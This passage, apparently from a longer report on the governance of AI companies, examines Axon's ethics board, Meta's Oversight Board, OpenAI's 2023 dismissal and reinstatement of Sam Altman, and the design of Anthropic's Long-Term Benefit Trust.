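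Google's internal reviewers may have had more success with a narrower question. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. Turner quotes a Bloomberg report that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, although Google officially blamed a lack of resources. Hassabis himself has asked for a standards body within the US government to govern frontier developers, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

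### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon's AI Ethics Board lasted about four years. Its twelve members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine of them credited the board with keeping facial recognition off Axon's products and getting the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. The board's advice was not binding, and Axon sometimes ignored it.

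Axon's board spent more than a year considering a proposal to put Tasers on drones. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a narrow trial, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, the members also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began work on a public report.

Then a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, and less than ten days later, on 2 June, Axon announced that it had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It proposed stationing them in schools and other public places, alongside surveillance cameras with live video. The board had never considered this use. Its former chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required (*Axon’s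 Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead because the drone could save lives and the idea belonged in the public debate (*Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, MPR News, 2022).

Within days, nine of the twelve members resigned. According to UAS Vision, one of them, Wael Abd-Almageed, told Reuters about the resignations before Smith announced on 5 June that Axon was pausing the project "in light of feedback". In his statement about the pause, quoted in Police Magazine, Smith also played down the original announcement, calling a Taser drone in schools "an idea, not a product".

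### Whether resignation worked as a sanction

The resignations probably did have an effect over those few days. Smith was still defending the project the week before, and he paused it once the resignations were about to become news. But there was also a public outcry, and it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the pause. The resignations probably made the outcry harder to dismiss, since the people leaving had studied the drone for a year and had worked with Axon on other products.

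Over the next year the sanction lost its effect. In September 2022 Axon set up a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products a year. An Axon executive vice president leads the council, though the company calls it independent. The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports were apparently no longer on Axon's website. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw opportunities to explore "less-lethal robotic payloads", and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for police and military use.

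Axon still showed some caution. It told The Markup that the Taser drone was at an early stage, that it had nothing for sale and that it needed to do substantial ethical work first. It had shipped no Taser drones by its 2022–2023 annual report, and it pledged never to build lethal ones. By April 2025 it was bringing Sky-Hero's drones to American police, but DRONELIFE (2025) described them as a way for SWAT teams to look inside a building before entering.

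The resignations seem to have delayed the drone and pushed Axon away from the plan for schools, but the members who resigned lost their access to the company. They had valued the board partly because it let them see what Axon was considering making and explain it to lawmakers and the public. They published a critical report in January 2023, but as outsiders they could no longer see Axon's next proposal before everyone else did.

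A threat to resign might have had more effect than the resignations if Smith had taken it seriously. He made the announcement even though he knew the board had just voted against a much milder plan and its chair had pleaded with him. He either did not expect a mass walkout or did not think it would matter much. Members can resign only once, and the company can then replace them with people less likely to threaten to resign.

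The number of members who left and the publicity around their departure also mattered. No one else left DeepMind's health panel with Bracken, and Hodson's account of Bracken's reasons appeared more than a year later. No one has reported that DeepMind changed anything in response. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who left Axon's board, later told The Markup that ethics was good but "law needs to be a backstop".

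### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up its outside board much more securely. It announced the first 20 members of the Oversight Board in May 2020, including a former prime minister of Denmark and a former editor of the Guardian, and the board published its first decisions in January 2021. Users can appeal to the board over posts that Meta has removed or left up, and Meta can also refer cases to it. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a post unless doing so could break the law.

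A separate trust funds Meta's Oversight Board. Meta put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, and it cannot take back what it has given. The trustees can remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case. The trust still depends on Meta for money, so the board's independence is safest while the trust is well funded.

When the board recommends a change of policy, Meta only has to consider it and publish a reply, normally within 60 days. In 2023, for example, the board ruled that Meta must take down a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but Meta declined.

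By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta had implemented or made progress on about three quarters of them. This is a much better record than that of any other board in this section, and some of the changes were useful, such as telling users which rule they had broken. But the figure combines finished work with work under way, and it gives a clearer sentence in a rulebook the same weight as a change to how Meta treats heads of state. For some recommendations, the board's only evidence that Meta acted is Meta's own statement.

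Meta can also bypass the board on the decisions that matter most to it. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, and it loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, but could not suspend them. The board has also had trouble getting information. In 2021, after a newspaper revealed a system that gave prominent users special treatment, the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about it.

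The charter covers content on Meta's platforms, not the AI models that Meta trains, so the board cannot require a safety test or delay a model's release. It deals with AI mainly when somebody posts AI output or when Meta uses AI to moderate posts. In 2024, for example, the board criticised Meta's policy on manipulated media in a case about an altered video of President Biden, and Meta then began labelling AI-generated content more widely.

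Extending the charter to cover models would not be enough, because the board is designed to correct mistakes after they happen. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post or take down a dangerous one. But it has released several of its models by publishing their weights, the numbers a trained model runs on, and nobody can recall weights once other people have copied them. A board for AI would need to see the evidence and decide before publication.

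### Binding power, money and publicity

Companies seem most willing to give boards binding power when little is at stake in each decision. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring one post, and it kept control of the policies that affect its whole business. DeepMind's agreement is the exception if it was as strong as Hodson's source believed, but it applied to a technology that did not yet exist. A frontier model's release date can be worth billions of dollars, so a company's willingness to obey rulings on individual posts is weak evidence that it would accept a ruling on a model.

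Separate funding protects a board from being abolished. Google ended its council with a note on a web page, and Axon replaced its critics with a body under one of its own executives. Meta could ignore its board in January 2025, but abolishing it would have meant openly abandoning a charter and a trust that it had spent years promoting. A board that survives can keep raising the same problem, which is probably one reason Meta has adopted so many recommendations. Separate funding would also have preserved Google's council, but it would not have given the council any authority over face recognition.

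Publicity was the only real way Axon's board could put pressure on the company, and it worked because most people can see what might go wrong with an armed drone in a classroom without an expert to explain it. A test suggesting that a model could help somebody make a pathogen is much harder to explain, and the details may be too dangerous to publish. Members of a frontier developer's board may also be bound by confidentiality, unlike Huppert's panel. If they resign, they may be able to tell the public little more than that they have lost confidence in the company.

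Developers could still copy Meta's duty to reply publicly to recommendations, leaving out sensitive details. This would be a small burden and would make bad news harder to hide. But a developer could launch a model long before a 60-day deadline for its reply.

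## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

Unlike the boards at Google, Axon and Meta, OpenAI's nonprofit board could remove the people who ran the company. On 17 November 2023 it announced that it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The directors explained little at the time. Much of the evidence emerged later in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its nonprofit purpose. Former directors and executives testified under oath at the trial, which began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk runs a rival developer, xAI, and his lawyers asked mostly about Altman's faults because they wanted the jury to distrust him. OpenAI's lawyers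 wanted the people who had dismissed Altman to look careless.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise money for computing power, and the nonprofit kept control through a subsidiary that managed the company. OpenAI capped investors' returns and warned them in writing that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft supplied the servers and invested $10 billion in 2023 but had no seat on the board.

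The directors therefore owed their duties to the mission, not to the investors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert, told the jury that choosing and assessing the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs. He said directors may properly dismiss a chief executive if they decide that person is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reported the testimony of Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018. She had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist investor pressure, but it depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed.

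By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. The outside directors were McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Three other directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it became feasible only when those departures left a majority who were not obviously friendly with Altman.

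The board had six members, so dismissing Altman required four votes. Since Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, all four other directors had to, including Sutskever, who worked under Altman and owned a stake in the company.

### From the vote to Altman's return

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the same document made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. On Friday the board said in a short statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company the same day.

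By Saturday the directors were under heavy pressure to change their minds. Other executives and industry leaders publicly supported Altman, and hundreds of employees joined an online campaign for his return. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger.

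Negotiations over Altman's return went on through Sunday. D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to a new arrangement, but Altman wrote to Murati that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo it would not work. The board then announced that it stood by its decision, saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. It replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. When Altman asked Murati at about 2:30 on Monday morning whether the signs were good or bad, she replied that they were "directionally very bad."

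On Monday 20 November Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. Nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed, three days after the board announced it. Field puts the final number of signatures at more than 750. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, gives more than 700 out of about 770 employees.

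OpenAI announced a settlement late on 21 November, California time. Altman returned as chief executive but did not at first rejoin the board, and he accepted an outside investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

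Microsoft had no vote on any of this, but it had influence. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports Nadella's testimony that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors in case Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella described this as making suggestions, but Microsoft had just offered to employ OpenAI's entire staff.

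### What the directors had against Altman

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever confided to her that he was worried about Altman. She said the directors acted because of "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, which also includes Altman's reply). After several conversations, the three independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting evidence, and he assembled a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever told his questioners that he had thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

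Toner's best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she found out about it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. ChatGPT was a low-key research preview that few people at OpenAI expected to become so popular, so Altman may not have thought it worth mentioning. But a board that is supposed to oversee releases on the public's behalf cannot do much if it hears about them when the public does.

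McCauley described "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them, and said his behaviour had repeatedly caused crises. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that she blamed him for a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" that had spread to other leaders.

Murati had complained about Altman's management long before the dismissal. In a document from September 2022, which she apparently gave him directly, she wrote that constant panic was causing chaos and that he took his concerns about her work to other people. In testimony the court heard in May 2026, she said he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). She stood by all of this but called her concerns "completely management related", which is far from saying that Altman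 should go.

Within weeks of Altman's dismissal, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the reason was a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). At the trial, she again said that ChatGPT's safety had not been the directors' main worry, and added that relationships with investors had made their actual concerns worse (Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*). But Altman's honesty still mattered for safety, because the directors had to rely on what he told them about it.

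### The disputed safety reviews

Two of the complaints concerned safety procedures. One was that GPT-4 went into use in India before it had been reviewed by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed new models before release. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists that episode among the red flags that led to the dismissal. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said a similar complaint was about a test that Microsoft had run, which makes it less clear how much Altman was to blame.

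The other complaint was about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model did not need to go to the panel. When a lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, what Altman said was true, she answered no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She called the difference a "misalignment" between the two men.

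Business Insider's account of McCauley's testimony places the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, which seems to run the two episodes together.

Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman told her something Kwon did not confirm, but it does not establish that GPT-4 Turbo was not reviewed. Sutskever had cited the episode in his memo as an example of lying, but under questioning he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, or even whether Altman had wanted it to. He had never asked Kwon. Molo told the jury that Altman had released the model without a review. Schizer said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model proved safe, but he was answering a hypothetical question and had not investigated the facts.

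The directors could have resolved much of this without judging anybody's character. If the Deployment Safety Board had reported to them directly, they would have known which models it had reviewed and when.

### Altman's answer, the outside review and the verdict

Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. When Molo said that people he had done business with called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say so (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Taylor again vouched for Altman's openness, and pointed out that Altman had recused himself from approving a 2024 deal with Reddit, in which he holds a stake. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour for which the board had supposedly dismissed Altman.

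The closest thing to an independent assessment came from the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for Taylor and Summers. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or security. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale also faulted the directors for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

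These findings partly support both sides. The directors did nothing improper by dismissing Altman, but other sensible directors might have kept him. OpenAI published only a summary, which does not settle whether Altman misled the board. Sutskever said he had no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI announced the results.

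*Musk v. Altman* ended on 18 May 2026, when nine jurors found after two hours of deliberation that Musk had waited too long to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims, as Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Musk's claim failed because he missed a deadline, so the verdict does not show whether the claim had merit. The dispute was about Musk's donations and OpenAI's profits, and nobody asked the jury whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk's lawyers raised the dismissal to damage Altman's credibility, and in their closing argument they said that even OpenAI's board had not trusted him (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). The verdict neither clears Altman of lying to the board nor confirms the testimony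 against him.

### How the directors reached their decision

Sutskever sent his memo to the three independent directors in a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He did not send it to Altman. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This fear was reasonable for people who already believed that Altman manipulated the board, but it also ruled out questioning him or anybody who might warn him.

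This weakened the evidence. Sutskever thought that most or all of the screenshots in the memo had come from Murati. He wrote, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had once pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check with Lightcap. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, has denied that it fired Altman. The memo named several colleagues whom the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever knew of no such interviews. When asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it had not occurred to him. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

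Some of the evidence was firsthand. Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner and McCauley could draw on years of their own dealings with Altman. The secondhand evidence was not necessarily wrong, since Murati has repeated her most serious allegation under oath. But the directors had not tested it when they acted, and they had little they could safely show to a sceptical employee.

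The directors also depended on Murati to lead the company after the dismissal. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Yet Murati did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision, and Toner thought she failed to see that this was partly up to her. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind". Murati showed no interest in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had influenced them.

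OpenAI's directors seem to have mistaken Mira Murati's complaints about Sam Altman for a willingness to replace him. It was their job to find out whether she was willing before they named her interim chief executive in the announcement of his dismissal.

Sutskever also criticised the process, saying in his deposition that it was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". At the trial he added that the directors had accepted poor legal advice. His criticism is odd because he had thought about removing Altman for a year, and he is hardly a detached witness. He voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter against it. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. But Nadella called the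 whole affair "amateur city", and WilmerHale made much the same criticism of the directors' haste as Sutskever did.

The directors' worst misjudgment was about the staff. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. She had a point legally, since a nonprofit dedicated to safe AGI has no duty to preserve a company that endangers that goal. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he did not think OpenAI was in them. The directors had not given employees any reason to think that OpenAI's situation was so extreme.

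Toner said that an OpenAI lawyer also tried to pressure her into reversing the decision by arguing that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart. This argument would have been stronger at an ordinary company, but hearing it from OpenAI's own lawyer during a revolt must have been unnerving.

### The call with Anthropic

On the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, the remaining directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever said that Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a board call. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The Information noted that this might have put Amodei in charge of both companies.

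In Sutskever's account, Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger, but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. Toner has publicly disputed his account. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the meeting took place, so that is fairly secure, but the claims about who proposed the merger and who favoured it rest on his memory alone, of a chaotic weekend.

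OpenAI's lawyer used the deposition to suggest a conflict of interest. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, and about Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband. She also brought up an October 2023 article in which Toner criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He had discussed it with Altman and, at least at one point, had supported asking Toner to leave the board, though a few weeks later he joined her in dismissing Altman.

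None of this shows that Toner acted for Anthropic's benefit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first and to help it instead, so a merger was less outlandish for this nonprofit than it would be for most companies. Still, a director with ties to a competitor should expect people to question her motives if the board considers merging with it. The call also suggests that the directors dismissed Altman without a firm plan for running OpenAI and were looking for one afterward.

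### Why the decision did not hold

The legal structure worked mostly as its founders had promised. Four directors removed one of the best-known executives in the industry, and the investors had no vote to stop them. The structure was less effective at keeping the directors informed. They relied on Altman to tell them what was happening at the company, and when they stopped believing him they relied on Sutskever and Murati, who both worked for him and both changed sides within days. The structure also allowed Altman and Brockman to sit on the board that supervised them. After three other directors left, one hesitant director could have blocked any attempt to remove Altman.

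The case against these particular directors is stronger. They could have hired a law firm to interview Kwon and the others before the vote, when the interviews might have changed the decision or helped to defend it. With better preparation, they would have had an interim chief executive ready to say publicly that the dismissal was right. They might also have given employees one concrete example of what Altman had done. Each of these steps risked a leak, and Altman might have used the warning to organise against them, but he managed to do that over the weekend anyway.

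Even well-prepared directors would have faced the takeover by hiring that Tallarita described. Microsoft already owned the servers and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and the nonprofit had authority only over people who stayed. This explanation is the most worrying for anyone who wants to rely on expert boards, because it would apply to any developer whose staff a richer company wanted to hire.

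More than 750 people signed the letter against the four directors of the safety-focused board, but not all of them did so out of support for Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that without him the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. "It was my understanding at the time," she said, that his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Her stated reason did not concern the value of her shares or the directors' behaviour.

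Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee values an intact OpenAI without Altman at 1, an intact OpenAI with him at 0.6, and a mass move to Microsoft at 0. She prefers the outcome the directors want, but backing them is a gamble. If the company has a probability *p* of surviving Altman's departure, the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, while his return is worth a certain 0.6. She should therefore back the directors only if she thinks *p* is above 0.6. As more of her colleagues sign the employees' letter, *p* falls, and even people who agree with the board have more reason to sign.

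Sutskever similarly said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* quotes him calling his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary". Murati told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. She may be right, but the presence of her name at the top of the letter added to the risk of collapse.

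All this suggests that a board could win such a fight. The employees' threat was strong because each expected the others to leave, and the directors could have influenced that expectation. If Murati had defended the dismissal on Friday and told her colleagues what she had told the directors, many of them might have waited to see what happened. The directors' mistakes and Microsoft's offer probably both mattered. With only one case, nobody can say whether a more careful board would have prevailed, though it would certainly have had a better chance. But a board that can succeed only if a senior executive publicly takes its side has less independent power than OpenAI's legal documents implied.

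Dismissal was also a blunt response to the problems the directors described. They wanted truthful reports and proper reviews of new models. They could have ordered that no model be released without written proof of its safety review. This would have addressed part of the problem directly, and employees would have found it hard to portray as a coup. Altman might have evaded the order, but then the directors would have had a specific breach to show the staff.

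The failed attempt also left the two directors who had been most openly critical of Altman without a vote. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team, which had worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Jan Leike, who had led it with Sutskever, left for Anthropic after concluding that management would not give the team the resources it had promised, Fortune reported. Campbell's own team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, was gone by the end of the year. About half of its members, including Campbell, left OpenAI rather than take other jobs there. OpenAI might have made the same cuts even if the directors had never challenged Altman.

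## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the company's chief executive, but when it did, the decision was reversed after five days. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects and removes directors. A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive or halt a release, but the trust cannot do either itself.

The idea for the trust dates from at least 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early investment round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for flaws in the design. It announced the finished trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman.

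### How the trust elects directors

When it closed its Series C funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust may hold. The stock gives the trust the right to elect and remove certain directors, but practically no claim on profits. Morley and colleagues describe a plan in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. The same deal gave investors in Series C and later rounds a board seat.

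Five trustees decide how to use the Class T stock. According to Anthropic, they own no shares in the company, receive none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. They serve one-year terms and, after consulting the company, vote on who serves next. Annual votes make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, and about as easy to drop one who is a nuisance.

The trust's purpose mirrors the company's. Trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. The trust's terms do not require them to put safety first, and a trustee who wanted directors to ignore profit altogether would probably break those terms.

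### Directors instead of a veto

Anthropic and its lawyers explained the trust in 2023 without discussing a veto over models, but their reasoning makes the choice fairly easy to understand. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may weigh the public's interests, but the stockholders who elect them care mainly about returns. The designers therefore gave some of the votes to people with no financial stake, creating what Anthropic called "a different kind of stockholder".

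The trustees' power to elect directors could affect every decision the board makes, including those the trustees never hear about, because directors tend to remember who elected them. A veto would affect only the models that somebody brought to the trustees. It would also require part-time trustees to judge test results quickly and take the blame for a lost launch. Anthropic expected the board to keep making the important decisions, with trustees as advisers.

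The drawback is that this arrangement is slow. Suppose the trustees learn on Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think it is dangerous. They can advise the managers and the board to wait, and the board can stop the release if most directors agree. Otherwise, the trustees have to remove some directors and, by Friday, seat replacements who are willing to overrule management in their first week, an upheaval much like OpenAI's in November 2023. Even the replacements would be free to disagree with the trustees.

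The trustees get advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares.

Reports differ on whether the trust can do more than receive notice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. But Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that Anthropic told investors the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

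### Trustees and directors since 2023

Nine people have served as trustees, and five of them have left.

| Trustee | Known for | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Running the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Jason Matheny | Running the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment research | 2023 | April 2024 |
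| Kanika Bahl | Running Evidence Action, a global health charity | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Running effective altruism organisations | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Running a national security think tank | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Serving on California's Supreme Court | January 2026 | By October 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Chairing the US Federal Reserve | June 2026 | |
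| Christopher Stubbs | Physics at Harvard | October 2026 | |

Going by these dates, the trust had all five trustees only for its first few months and has had three or four ever since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counted four in late October, with one seat empty.

The trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Anthropic (2026) quotes Shah crediting the trustees with both appointments. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and a White House official in President Trump's first term, joined the board in February 2026. On 14 April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority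 on the seven-member board, well over a year before the four-year deadline.

Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell. The LessWrong writer concludes by elimination that the trust did, since four of the seven seats belong to it and someone must fill the fourth. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston first thought so too, then decided that Anthropic was more likely to be counting its president, Daniela Amodei, as the fourth. A majority that included a co-founder who helps run the company would be much less independent.

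The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on 22 May. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops listed each board seat. The directors then were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi (whom investors had elected), Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

With six directors, the board can split three to three, and the chief executive then breaks the tie, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If all three directors in the trust's seats had wanted to delay a model that summer and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei would have voted for release as a director and then broken the tie as chief executive. The trust exists mainly to appoint directors, and the trustees could have prevented such a tie by filling the empty seat. They left it empty for more than four months while Anthropic prepared the largest share offering in history, although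 a careful search takes time and they may have had a good candidate who needed months to leave another job.

In late October, Anthropic told investors that the trust's directors would be a majority of the board's "authorized members". The phrase refers to seats, so the statement stays true while one is empty.

Critics also question the trustees' expertise. Of the first trustees, Matheny and Christiano knew the most about AI risk, and both left within eight months (Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026). Kingston thinks later trustees have strong expertise in foreign policy and economic disruption but less in the loss of control over AI, though he notes that Bernanke endorsed a book warning about loss of control. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

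The directors the Trust chose have run companies and managed large sums of money, and none is an alignment researcher. There is still a reasonable case for them. Anthropic pointed out that Narasimhan had overseen more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, so he has presumably seen promising products fail their safety trials and had to accept it. A director with that experience may be better at refusing a launch than someone who understands the models but has never had to disappoint investors, though he would need someone to explain the test results to him.

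### Who can overrule the trustees

From the start, Anthropic let stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues list three ways to make an important amendment. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can act alone, or the trustees and stockholders can agree on the change. The trustees could also agree on one with the directors, but this option ended when the trust gained the power to elect most of them, presumably because the trustees would then have been bargaining with their own appointees.

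Anthropic defended this last route as a "failsafe". Few people get a new kind of institution right on the first try, and without an override, five people who choose their own successors could have misused their power indefinitely. The required supermajority also grows as the trust gains power, which makes the override harder to use.

It is a fair argument for having an override, but the trust's ability to resist investors depended on the size of the supermajority, which Anthropic did not give. An early profile of the company by The Information called it "unspecified". A few large investors might have quickly reached a threshold of two-thirds of the shares, but almost nobody could have reached 95%. The charter did not help, because loops found nothing in it that lets stockholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism had to be in the trust agreement.

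Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for three years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it became public on 26 October 2026 as an exhibit to the company's share-offering documents. Until then, people who relied on the trust as a safeguard had only Anthropic's summary of it.

### What the share offering changed

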